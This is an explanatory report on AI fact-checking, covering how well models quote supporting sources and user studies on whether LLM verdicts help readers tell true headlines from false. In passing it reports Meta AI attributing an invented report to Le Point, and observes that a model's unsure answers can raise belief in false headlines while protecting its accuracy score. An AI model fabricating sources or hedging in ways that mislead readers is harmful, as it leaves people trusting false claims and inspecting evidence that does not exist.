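Some of the failures probably occurred because the instructions called for a short quotation. When the researchers asked instead for a quotation that supported every point, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 37.1 to 54.0 per cent and GPT-5 mini's from 78.3 to 88.6 per cent. Claude scored 43.4 and 43.2 per cent in two repeats of the original test, so part of its improvement may be ordinary variation.

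A supported claim can still be wrong if the guideline is out of date. The models also had an easier task than a fact-checker, since they chose their own claims and received relevant documents. But the same requirement could be useful in fact-checks, because professionals want evidence they can inspect themselves. Code that checks the cited source for an exact quotation would catch an invented report, such as the one Meta AI attributed to *Le Point*, but it wouldn't catch a genuine quotation that is irrelevant, like the one about the prank website.

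### Do the verdicts help readers?

Even a correct verdict is of little use if readers ignore or misunderstand it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested this in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023, final version 2024). They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw human fact-checks.

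ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, with three correct verdicts, four wrong ones and 13 unsure answers.

The study measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Participants who had to see ChatGPT's fact-checks scored 4.5 percentage points lower than those who saw none, though the difference was not statistically significant. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points.

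ChatGPT's mistakes and unsure answers affected what readers believed and were willing to share. When it wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.8 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points and willingness to share it by 9.8. Its unsure answers often said that the event was possible, which some readers may have taken as mild support. Only two false headlines received unsure answers, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Still, abstaining may mislead readers even when it protects a model's accuracy score.

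The experiment can't show whether people would respond differently to equally accurate fact-checks from a human and a model, because the two kinds it tested differed in other ways. The human fact-checks began with a clear, correct verdict and included a judgment of the publisher's trustworthiness, while ChatGPT gave a correct verdict on only 21 of the 40 headlines. The researchers also collected the responses to the human fact-checks about a year later.

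Participants who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers were more likely to believe false headlines when they looked, even when ChatGPT had correctly called those headlines false. People may have looked mainly when they already found a headline believable, so this doesn't show that the answers misled them.

Later experiments have been more encouraging. Renault and colleagues showed fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity to 1,592 Americans and found that their beliefs became more accurate, by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checks. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew that it came from Perplexity.

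In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received personalized replies from a model moved closer to the facts than a control group did. The benefit may not extend to claims that people later judge without AI. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with AI lowered belief in false claims but did not build lasting skill at telling true from false.

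Readers may also do better if they judge the evidence as well as the verdict. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 people verdicts from Qwen2.5 14B, a 2024 model, on eight claims each. Participants decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. They could read two evidence documents on the same page, and some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty.

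Participants most often named the documents as the most useful information, whether the model was right or wrong and whether or not they had seen an explanation. Those who trusted the system more tended to rely on its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents. These are self-reports, so they don't prove that reading the documents led to better decisions.

Making the evidence easy to open may matter a great deal. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on at least one source link only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. In their own study, Warren and colleagues removed the source names from their documents, but participants still tried to judge how reliable each source was.
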